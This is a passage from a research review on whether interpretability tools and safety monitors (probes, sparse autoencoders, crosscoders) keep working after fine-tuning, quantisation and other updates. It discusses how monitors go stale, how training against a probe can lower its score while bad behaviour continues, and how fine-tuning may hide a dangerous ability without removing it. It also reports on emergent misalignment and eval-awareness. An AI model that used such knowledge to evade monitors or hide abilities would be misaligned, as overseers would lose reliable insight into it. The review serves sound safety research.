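Blending towards the base model does a lot of harm even though the base model itself predicts Wikipedia text well, probably because Wang blended only the blocks and left the successor's input and output layers in place. If so, the experiment tests whether the base model's blocks still work inside the successor. They do after most instruction tuning but not after continued pretraining.

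However, a base model's blocks can fit into its fine-tuned version without doing the same job as the blocks they replace. Wang put all 28 of the base model's blocks into the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, and it scored 74.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 72.9% with its own blocks. This mostly shows that the exam tests what the base model already knew. When Mistral-7B received all its base model's blocks, it went back to continuing the text it was given instead of following instructions, so its ability to act as a chatbot had depended on a relative change of 0.6% in the weights.

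Post-training changes can also be large. The first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model moved by 0.61 in post-training, further than the small code model moved in continued pretraining, while its successor Gemma 2 moved by only 0.049. Wang gives only the distance in this comparison, and rescaling can inflate that measure. Still, the amount of training seems to matter more than its name. All eight main pairs date from 2024, before developers began using far more computing power for reinforcement learning, so they may understate how much post-training changes current models.

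### The same circuit, strengthened

Similar weights make it plausible that a successor still works in the same way as its parent, but testing this requires following a particular behaviour. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) did so in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, using Llama-7B as the parent. In their task, a text lists the contents of seven lettered boxes and the model must say what one of them contains. They chose this task because fine-tuning on arithmetic makes models much better at it, even though arithmetic has nothing to do with boxes.

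They located the circuit in the parent by path patching, a version of patching that swaps the signal between two components instead of a component's whole output. They worked backwards from the model's output and found 72 attention heads. They then kept the same 72 heads in three successors, replaced each remaining head's output with its average, and measured accuracy.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | The parent's 72 heads |
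|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

In the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, the original circuit alone outperformed the whole model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had improved the circuit's heads. The circuit still scored about ten points below the whole fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning had also added something. A new search of these two models found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72.

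Some heads find the correct box's position in the list, others carry that position to the end of the prompt, and a last group uses it to retrieve the object. The researchers showed this by copying activations from a prompt in which the correct box was at a different position. The model then named the object at the copied position. Each group had the same function in all four models.

Finally, they ran the same prompt through the parent and the successor and copied the fetching heads' outputs from the successor into the parent. This raised the parent's accuracy to the successor's, which could only happen if both models encode the information in compatible coordinates. A frozen probe also requires this compatibility.

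The evidence that the mechanism is unchanged is strong, but it covers only one task and three fine-tuned models. Prakash and colleagues mapped only attention heads and left every MLP running. They compared against random sets of heads, which had almost zero accuracy. This baseline is rather easy to beat, since circuits of heads for different tasks tend to share many components. The experiments on what each group of heads does are better evidence for the result.

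### A thin wrapper over an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues came to a similar view in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), using models whose abilities they had designed. They made some with Tracr, which turns a short program into transformer weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, the parent model had learned to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*.

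In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could find the number of *b*s by counting *a*s and adding one. Parents with little practice at counting *b*s produced successors that relied on this shortcut, which did well on strings with one more *b* than *a* and badly on other strings. Deleting only 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a*s and made the successors worse at the new task. A linear probe could usually still read the number of *a*s from the successor's activations. Jain and colleagues call the few altered neurons a wrapper around an intact ability.

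An intact ability should also return quickly when the successors are retrained on the original task. Where the parent had practised both letters, the old skill returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. Where the successor had used the shortcut, it took about 3,000 steps, a fairly modest improvement on the 4,500 needed by a model that had learned to count *b* first and had never counted *a*.

A more realistic test used small models that write children's stories. Researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. In one version, fine-tuning reduced twists to 12% of stories, and 30 steps of retraining brought them back to 56%, while a model that had never seen twists went from 12% to 31%. So a developer who thinks fine-tuning has removed a dangerous ability may only have hidden it.

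The wrapper result depends on gentle training. Jain and colleagues used learning rates a tenth or a hundredth of those in pretraining. At the higher of these rates, and with no shortcut in the data, the Tracr model's attention pattern did change. Wrappers appeared when the model could handle the fine-tuning task with a capability it already had.

### When the wiring changes

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) traced circuits before and after fine-tuning and found that most components stayed, while the connections between them (edges) changed considerably. Edges were added and deleted mainly in the middle layers. New components appeared in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed.

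Some of that rewiring could be measurement noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports 330 searches for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with a later year than the one given. The model was the same each time, but the search settings varied. Of 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Such noise would not obviously explain why the changes cluster in the middle layers, so that part of the finding is probably more reliable.

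Fine-tuning is most likely to make real changes inside a model when the task is new to it. Llama-7B could already track boxes, and the letter-counting models already had a related skill. Developers sometimes look for the neurons that matter for a task and then fine-tune only those. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Interpretability* that this picks the wrong neurons when the task is new and the model has nothing suitable to reuse, because the neurons that look important before fine-tuning differ drastically from those the model uses for the task afterwards.

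They try to predict the later set from the earlier weights. They fine-tune briefly, on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate, to get a small step Δ*θ* in the direction that training would take. Let *E* be a neuron's importance, estimated by patching, and let *S*(*θ*) be the rate at which that importance changes as the weights *θ* change. If full training goes *K* times as far in the same direction, then

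*E*(after) ≈ *E*(before) + ½ [*S*(*θ*) + *S*(*θ* + *K*Δ*θ*)] · *K*Δ*θ*

The method averages the rate of change at the two ends of the path and multiplies it by the path's length. Nobody knows the right *K* in advance, so the method averages over ten values. On Mistral-7B, fine-tuning the predicted neurons worked better than fine-tuning those that existing methods picked. The method's advantage over simply examining the briefly tuned model grew as the tasks got harder. Better fine-tuning is indirect evidence about mechanisms, but it suggests that the changes follow a direction partly visible at the start.

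Fine-tuning can change a model's internals more when it changes how the model generates text. Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right and each token depends only on earlier ones. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, using the text on both sides. Developers can convert the first kind into the second by further training. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two such conversions, from Qwen2.5-7B to Dream and from LLaMA-2-7B to DiffuLLaMA.

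For each task, they kept the 1,000 most important edges in the parent and in the successor and computed the Jaccard overlap between the two sets. They also calculated the average layer at which the important computation happens. Each cell below gives the Qwen pair first, then the LLaMA pair.

| Task | Edge overlap | Average layer, parent → successor |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 0.19; 0.09 | 17.5 → 20.4; 18.2 → 19.8 |
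| Naming a later year | 0.29; 0.05 | 18.7 → 14.4; 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 0.01; 0.03 | 16.5 → 4.8; 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 0.23; 0.02 | 13.7 → 3.8; 13.1 → 3.9 |

The clearest change is in the depth at which the computation happens. In the arithmetic and missing-phrase tasks, where the answer depends on the whole sequence, it moved about 10 layers earlier in both pairs. It moved slightly later for the John-and-Mary sentence, which a model can complete from the preceding text. The converted models also became better at the arithmetic task. Dream solved 48% of the problems, compared with 24% for its parent.

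Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves the inherited pathways in the left-to-right tasks, or changes them modestly. The overlaps only weakly support this, because they are low in every row and the Qwen pair scores higher on the missing phrase than on the John-and-Mary sentence. It is hard to tell how much of a low overlap reflects real change without the same figure for an unchanged model or for ordinary fine-tuning. The conversion also changed the training objective, the data and the way the model answers together, so the shift in depth can't be attributed to the diffusion objective alone.

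### Counting new features

A circuit covers one behaviour at a time, but a dictionary of features could give a wider view. One simple approach is to apply the parent model's sparse autoencoder (SAE) to both the parent and the fine-tuned model. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 worked maths problems. The 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Suppressing the most changed features quickly ruined the model's maths, while suppressing random ones had little effect.

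Much of this was predictable from the unmodified model. Zhang and colleagues put worked solutions into its prompt and recorded which features responded. Of the 100 features that responded most, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. But an SAE trained on the unmodified model has no feature for a concept that only the fine-tuned model has, so it can detect changes in existing features but not new ones.

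Anthropic researchers developed the crosscoder in 2024 to fill this gap. A crosscoder reads both models' activations for the same text and produces one list of feature strengths *z*ⱼ. Each feature has two directions, *d*ⱼ for rebuilding the parent's activation *x* and *d*′ⱼ for rebuilding the successor's activation *x*′. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + ‖*x*′ − *x̂*′‖² + *λ* Σ *z*ⱼ (‖*d*ⱼ‖ + ‖*d*′ⱼ‖)

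The last term, the L1 penalty, keeps only a few features active at a time. If a feature exists only in the successor, its direction in the parent is useless and shrinks to zero length. Researchers therefore treated a zero-length parent direction as a sign that fine-tuning had created the feature.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the penalty can produce this sign by itself. For example, suppose a concept has size 2 in the successor and 0.4 in the parent, with *z* = 1 and *λ* = 1. The loss for a direction of length *r* is (2 − *r*)² + *r* in the successor, which is lowest at *r* = 1.5, and (0.4 − *r*)² + *r* in the parent, which is lowest at *r* = 0. The crosscoder therefore drops the parent's direction, and the concept looks new even though the parent already had it at a fifth of the strength.

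Splitting produces another artefact. A concept that both models share can occupy one entry with a direction for each model, or it can split into a "parent-only" entry and a "successor-only" entry. When the two split entries are active together, the total penalty is exactly the same as for the single entry, so training does not favour the single entry, which correctly shows the concept as shared.

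To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each supposedly new feature best explains the parent's activations, and divided that by the amount that best explains the successor's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the successor, and a ratio near 1 means the models share it. They also trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features, at a fixed average number per input, and doesn't penalize length. Under this rule, a concept split in two takes up two of the kept features instead of one. They tested both crosscoders, each with 73,728 features, on the base and chat models of Gemma 2 2B.

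| Feature appears in | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat model only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Both, with similar lengths | 53,569 | 62,373 |

The remaining features fall between these classes. Most of the 3,176 features failed the ratio test, while most of the 134 passed. The features that passed were also much easier to interpret. They include features for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of them are active mainly on the formatting markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

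Chat training may have created more than 134 features, since that figure depends on a cut-off. Of the 3,176 most chat-leaning features in the BatchTopK crosscoder, more passed the test than in the L1 version. Crosscoders also have a bias in the opposite direction, towards shared features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, that a shared feature reduces the error in two models while taking up one entry. A feature found in only one model has to be active very often to get an entry, so the crosscoder can miss rarer differences.

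In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) avoided this bias by training an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. They added what the SAE and the crosscoder had each captured to the base model's activations, then ran the results through the rest of the chat model. The SAE closed 88% of the gap in output between the base and chat models, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. It also found many more features specific to the chat model.

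Even a perfect count of these features would not show whether any of them is new. As Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that now responds to different text. They found some signs of old concepts responding to different text. In 109 pairs of one base-only and one chat-only feature from the L1 crosscoder, the two pointed in nearly the same direction, and about 60% of these pairs were active mainly on different text. In those cases, chat training seems to have kept the concept's direction nearly the same but changed which text activates it.

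### Narrow training leaves a readable trace

Researchers often study fine-tuning on "model organisms", models they have trained on one unusual thing so that they know what changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes. Others had trained on bad medical or financial advice, had learned to hide a secret word, or had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

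The method requires no knowledge of the training data. The researchers ran 10,000 random web texts through the parent and successor models and averaged the difference in their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated this average difference into words. They also scaled it up and added it to the successor's activations. With this addition, the cat-loving model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something about cat coffee.

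An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had trained on. With these clues and five questions, it identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models. With fifty questions and no clues, it did so for 39%. The traces remained readable when the researchers compared the successor with the original base model, even though that comparison also includes all the changes from chat training.

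The trace looks like overfitting. All the training examples share a theme, so the model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. To test this, the researchers replaced the activation along the trace's direction with the parent model's value. Prediction of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, and prediction of ordinary text got better in two of them. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training examples weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. However, mixing in ordinary text made some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, learn the false facts less well.

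Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind, so the researchers warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models that have gone through normal post-training. This warning applies to any test of whether structure survives, because a tool that easily detects the effects of a narrow fine-tune may miss the more scattered changes of a commercial update, and a shift that appears on every input may occur only after narrow training.

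### Which training keeps structure

The evidence suggests that modular and interpretable structure survives a standard round of instruction tuning. Neurons keep their roles, the models before and after tuning share most dictionary features, and in the one natural task with a full before-and-after analysis, the old circuit still accounted for most of the model's performance. Training seems to add some components and to make the model use old ones in new situations. These changes can be enough to turn a text predictor into an assistant, or to hide an ability the model still has.

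The size of the change is a rough guide to whether parent and successor blocks remain interchangeable. In Wang's blending tests, successors at a relative distance of 0.045 or less were interchangeable with their parents block by block. The one at 0.156 failed at both ends of the network, and those at 0.36 and 0.47 failed badly. The limit for these models therefore lies between 0.045 and 0.156, but relative distance can't provide a universal threshold because rescaling alone can change it.

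For continued pretraining, the blending tests show only that the code and maths models' parts are no longer interchangeable with the base model's. These models could still use many of the base model's circuits with altered weights. Testing that would require the kind of patching that Prakash and colleagues did on Llama-7B.

The effect of fine-tuning depends on the task as well as the amount of training. If the parent already has a usable ability, gentle training tends to strengthen it or add new computation around it. A task that is new to the parent probably recruits different neurons, and a switch from writing text left to right to filling in blanks can move a computation most of the way towards the input. An auditor who wants to reuse findings about the parent should therefore check what the successor can do that the parent could not, since those findings are least likely to cover the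 new behaviours.

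## Do interpretability tools built on one model still work on its successor?

Most features keep their direction through instruction tuning, but a tool that reads one exact direction can fail after a small shift. In June 2026, Duan published a benchmark that measures how often safety monitors fail this way.

### Frozen probes after routine updates

The parents were the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each, Duan trained linear probes for four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting personal information, detecting high-stakes situations, and telling unsafe prompts from safe ones that only sound alarming. Duan calls the last the refusal-compliance monitor. The probes read the final token of the prompt at six layers, and Duan trained five copies of each on different samples.

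Duan then applied twelve updates. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer resources to run. Three were LoRA adapters, trained to follow general instructions, to refuse unsafe requests, and to remove personal information from text. Another three were the same adapters merged into the model's weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantised model. Some quantised versions of Gemma were not publicly available, which left 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and copy.

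| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | Big drops (0.05 or more) | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Almost exactly the same probes failed whether the adapters were merged or unmerged, so the change in the weights caused the failures, not the way the model is served.

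The drops varied as much between monitors as between updates. Across all twelve updates, 57% of privacy probes had big drops, compared with 36% of harmfulness probes, 21% of high-stakes probes and 8% of refusal probes. Duan suggests that a detail such as a phone number occupies a minor direction that training easily displaces. Another possible reason is that two of the seven fine-tuning updates retrained how the model handles personal information. But training a model to refuse barely affected the refusal probes, so retraining a behaviour does not always break its monitor.

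I would not rely on this ranking for other models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) trained probes on the same unsafe and alarming-sounding prompts that Duan used for refusal. After the models were fine-tuned on refusals, the probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUC (out of 100) on Qwen2.5-3B and 5 to 8 points on Qwen2.5-7B.

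The overall failure rate also seems to depend on how researchers build the probe. Shire and Kim applied Duan's criteria to the harmfulness probes in their 18 comparisons, many of which were full conversions from a base model to a chat model, and none counted as stale. Their probes average activations over many tokens instead of reading only the last one, and they were trained on several times as many prompts. Either difference could make a probe more robust, though the two studies also used different data and models.

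Even these robust probes often failed at the alarm threshold. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons. In another, between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, it fell sharply, but the share of harmful prompts caught also dropped from 74% to 37%, while the AUC only went from 0.978 to 0.973. Similarity scores did not predict these failures either. False alarms roughly tripled from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, although CKA between the two models was at least 0.993 at every layer tested.

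### The signal moves more often than it disappears

New probes Duan trained on the successors recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC across 42 cases. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports the same pattern in small models that were still training. The old probes' performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps, but the information remained fully recoverable.

A probe can also still work after the direction it detects has turned quite far. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied base-model safety probes to four distilled successors, in which the safety direction had turned by 30 to 35 degrees. The probes' performance changed by between −0.011 and +0.010. Part of the reason is that the cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87, so most of the signal still lies along the old direction.

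However, training can remove information from a model's activations. Dingeto trained models to move their activations towards a reconstruction of those activations, which discarded whatever the reconstruction left out. Even newly trained probes then lost accuracy, although the models predicted text as well as before.

The recovery results are also limited evidence that internal structure survives. Duan's monitors detect properties of the prompt, and any competent language model can probably tell whether a prompt is dangerous. A new probe could therefore work on the successor even if the successor did not inherit the parent's way of detecting danger.

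### Translating the successor's activations back

Training a new probe requires labelled examples. Label-free realignment keeps the old probe and translates the successor's activations into the parent's coordinates:

1. Run a set of unlabelled prompts through the parent and record the activation *h*ᵢ that each produces at the probe's layer.
2. Run the same prompts through the successor and record *h*′ᵢ.
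3. Find a matrix *A* that makes *Ah*′ᵢ as close as possible to *h*ᵢ, for instance by minimising Σ‖*Ah*′ᵢ − *h*ᵢ‖².
4. For each new input, compute *Ah*′ and give it to the old probe, which scores it as *w*·(*Ah*′) + *b*.

In the earlier two-unit example, the parent's hidden units had values 2 and 1, and the successor's had values 0.4 and 2.2. Realignment would find the reverse rotation, which recovers the parent's values, since 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 2 and −0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 1. A probe that reads *a* from the first unit would then work again.

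Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations covering three of the updates. 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair only had to recover half of the lost AUC or bring it above 0.70, but the results were much better. The privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the parent. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes far worse, so the repair depends on matching the two models' activations correctly.

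Real drift involves more than rotation. Dingeto restored old probes in all nine cases with an affine map (multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant vector), but rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift. The rest required stretching or mixing along 16 to 64 dimensions.

The perfect record also depends on measuring performance by AUC. Shire and Kim fitted *A* in two ways, by penalised regression and as a pure rotation. Both kept AUC high, but with the old alarm threshold the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the regression and in 13 of 27 with the rotation. They also describe concurrent work on OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B in which realignment closed much of the gap but sometimes left a probe worse than before.

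### Describing an activation by its distance to examples

Realignment needs a new map after every update. Bakker and Louizos try to avoid this by using a description that does not depend on a model's coordinates. They choose a few hundred example texts, called anchors, and replace each activation *u* with its angle to every anchor's activation *v*:

*s*(*u*, *v*) = arccos( *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖) )

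With 300 anchors, every activation becomes a list of 300 angles, however wide the model is. Rotating the whole space or scaling it evenly doesn't change these angles. A probe trained on one model's angles can therefore run on another model's. The "global" version joins the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so there is no need to match layers between the two models.

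Anchored probes transfer surprisingly well between unrelated models. On trivia questions, they transferred well between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, while ordinary probes performed at chance even though the two models have the same width and depth. When the researchers chose the source model by testing candidates on other labelled models, transferred probes kept 85% to 99% of the above-chance AUC of an anchored probe trained on the target model, depending on the task. In one of the failures, a transferred probe that predicts whether a maths solution will be correct scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.79 for a probe trained on that model.

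The refusal fine-tuning experiment is the one relevant to successor models. The table shows the range of AUC points lost across four updates of each model.

| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchored, one layer | Anchored, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0–9.8 | 4.0–7.4 | 3.3–4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8–8.1 | 6.5–13.0 | 0.1–1.2 |

The joined version clearly helps, but probably not because rotation leaves angles unchanged. In this test the anchors kept their activations from the parent, so rotating the successor's activations would have changed every angle. Recomputing the anchors in the successor should have fixed that, but for the joined version it was no better on average and sometimes nearly doubled the loss. With a single layer, anchoring made results worse on the 7B model. Much of the benefit may therefore come from combining six layers, which could be tested by training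 an ordinary probe on the same six layers together.

### Old dictionaries on changed models

Training an SAE takes much more compute than training a probe, so reusing one saves more. Earlier work found that SAEs trained on base models mostly transfer to chat models. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue that this is because the features stay relevant while fine-tuning changes when and how strongly they are active. Their explanation fits the crosscoder pairs that pointed in nearly the same direction but responded to different text.

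Transfer is harder when the successor handles a new kind of input. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) took SAEs made for Llama 3.1 8B and trained them further on a successor that also accepts images. On text, the SAEs adapted quickly, left 0.5% of the variance unexplained, and kept their directions close to the originals. On image tokens, they left 3.7% unexplained, and their directions in the early layers rotated a lot.

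Another option is to keep one dictionary and translate each model's activations into it. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained a single SAE on four model families through adapters, then connected a fifth, OLMo, without retraining the SAE. For a typical feature, though, only 57% of the inputs that activated it in at least one of two models activated it in both.

The most detailed figures on frozen SAEs come from work on pruning, which sets a share of a model's weights to zero. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compares two pruning methods. One removes the smallest weights, and the other, Wanda, also takes into account how active each weight's input is. The paper then applies published SAEs to the pruned models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

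| Model | Pruning | Variance the old SAE leaves unexplained | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | none | 0.011 | 64 |
| | 30%, Wanda | 0.016 | 822 |
| | 50%, Wanda | 0.024 | 34,020 |
| | 50%, smallest weights | 0.077 | over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 0.267 | 410 |
| | 30%, Wanda | 0.283 | 489 |
| | 50%, Wanda | 0.373 | 904 |
| | 50%, smallest weights | 0.533 | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that people can keep using existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models pruned with Wanda, as long as no more than about half the weights are removed. I doubt this because of the perplexity results. With half its weights removed, Gemma 3 could barely predict text, yet the SAE trained on the original model still explained almost 98% of the variance in the pruned model's activations. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well even when the model no longer works, so good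 reconstruction doesn't mean that the model works as it did before.

They also trained new SAEs on the pruned models and looked for matching features. After Wanda removed 30% of the weights, 67% of Gemma 3's features and 79% of Gemma 2's had a match. But two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts shared fewer than 4% of their features. Pruning should not improve the match, so the likely reason for the higher rates is that the comparisons across models used SAEs with the same random start.

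A shared start might also explain why rare features survived pruning far better than common ones in the study. When pruning removed Gemma 3's smallest 30% of weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, against 15% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features are damaged more because they share more weights. But rare features also receive fewer training updates, so they may stay nearer to their starting point in both dictionaries. Whatever the cause, suppressing the surviving features affected the model's output no more than suppressing the others.

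### Following a model through training with fixed directions

A frozen tool can be useful because it does not change with the model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses fixed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to see which features of Gemma 3 1B are disturbed by each of four fine-tuning tasks. Tracking a few chosen directions takes even less compute.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, use such directions to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They track honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they gave the parent five instructions that express it and five that contradict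 it, each with 30 questions. The difference between the two average activations, scaled to length 1, is the trait's direction *d*. Every ten training steps they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and computed how far its average activation *h̄* had moved along each direction:

Δ*s* = (*h̄*(now) − *h̄*(start)) · *d*

They then trained a separate predictor for each of four models (7 to 9 billion parameters) to turn the seven numbers into an expected rate of misaligned answers. They counted a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, as dangerous if its measured rate exceeded 6%. On 468 checkpoints from datasets the predictors had not seen, they missed 4 of the 217 dangerous ones and raised 5 false alarms among the other 251. Predictors that used seven random directions missed 44% of the dangerous checkpoints, and those that used features from a small SAE missed 32%. The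 alarm usually came at the same checkpoint as the bad behaviour, so it is more useful as a replacement for expensive testing than as an advance warning.

Harmless training also moves a model along these directions. In a matched experiment, models were trained on the same prompts about extreme sports, with either dangerous or harmless answers. Harmless training moved Llama 72% as far as dangerous training did, and Qwen 65% as far. The pattern across all seven traits still distinguished dangerous from harmless training, with 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints missed and a false-alarm rate of 0.9%.

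The directions transfer better than the predictor that uses them. When full fine-tuning replaced LoRA, the method missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On the larger Qwen 14B, the main predictor missed every dangerous checkpoint until the researchers retrained it on that model's own data, which reduced the miss rate to 16%. If the starting model was already misaligned, retraining the predictor did not make it reliable. That last failure is worrying for repeated updates, because each round starts from the model produced by the previous one.

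Activation directions may show how training will change a model before the training begins. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used only activations on the training data to predict how preference training would change the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

### Written reasoning after reinforcement learning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and people can monitor this text without any tool for reading activations. Researchers have reached little agreement on how to measure whether the text stays legible through reinforcement learning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a 2025 definition is based on whether a human could follow the text but relies on an AI judge to decide, while other researchers that year asked people directly. It also cites a 2025 finding that reasoning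 models optimise for coherence over validity, so fluent text may still skip steps that a weaker reader needs. The content of the reasoning does change with more training. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, report that about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the 32-billion-parameter model mentions being tested. This result doesn't show whether the text became harder to read.

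### How far refitting can go

On the optimistic view, tools go stale but are easy to refit, so developers should refit them after every update. I think the evidence mostly supports this for a known concept and an ordinary fine-tune. Developers can also decide which monitors to check first. Duan trained a model to predict drops in monitor performance from information available before the update. Checking the 30% of combinations it rated riskiest caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler methods did.

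Refitting requires trusted data. Shire and Kim brought the false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target, on average, by resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts known to be harmless. When they used live traffic instead, and the share of harmful prompts in it rose from 1% to 5% between the two periods they compared, the adjusted monitors caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. Realignment also requires the parent's activations on the same prompts, so an organisation that downloads only the successor may be unable to do it.

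A repaired monitor can be accurate without making the model safe. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which a probe for harmful prompts kept its AUC after model compression, but this did not guarantee that the model still refused those prompts. Training directly against a monitor is riskier. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the bad behaviour continues.

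Realignment is especially weak at finding new features. The matrix *A* is trained to predict the parent's activations from the successor's. If fine-tuning creates a feature that the parent never had, and that feature doesn't help predict the parent's activations, the best *A* largely removes it from the old probe's input. The probe can then score exactly as it did on the parent while missing a newly learned mechanism. Finding such mechanisms requires a fresh search of the successor.

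## Does the change accumulate over a long series of updates?

Developers who refit their monitors after every update still need to know how the changes add up. If each update changes a model's activations by a tenth, the tenth successor might be very different from the original, or no further from it than the first successor was, depending on the directions of the updates.

### How successive changes add up

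Take one input and let *v*ⱼ be the change that update *j* makes to its activations. The total change *e* is the sum of these steps, and its squared size is

‖*e*‖² = Σ ‖*v*ⱼ‖² + 2 Σ ⟨*v*ₐ, *v*ᵦ⟩

The second sum runs over every pair of steps. The inner product is positive for a pair that points in similar directions, zero for a perpendicular pair, and negative when one step partly undoes the other. For ten updates of size 0.1:

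| How the steps relate | Sum of squared steps | Contribution of pairs | Total drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the same direction | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Slightly aligned (every cosine 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| All perpendicular | 0.10 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Slightly opposed (every cosine −0.05) | 0.10 | −0.045 | 0.23 |
| Each reverses the one before | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

The number of pairs of updates grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, so in a long chain even slight alignment between updates can account for most of the total drift. A hundred perpendicular updates of size 0.1 give a total drift of 1.0, but if every pair has a cosine of 0.1, the total is 3.3. A weak tendency that all the updates share, such as a push towards the same answer format, could therefore add more drift than any single large update.

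Updates can't stay perpendicular to one another forever. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* applies a result from 1974 to weight updates. If *m* updates use only *q* independent directions, with *m* greater than *q*, the average squared cosine between pairs of updates is at least (*m* − *q*) / (*q*(*m* − 1)). For 100 updates in 10 directions, this minimum is 0.09, which corresponds to a typical cosine of magnitude 0.3. Because the cosine is squared, the formula doesn't show whether the updates reinforce or undo each other.

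### A chain of seven tasks

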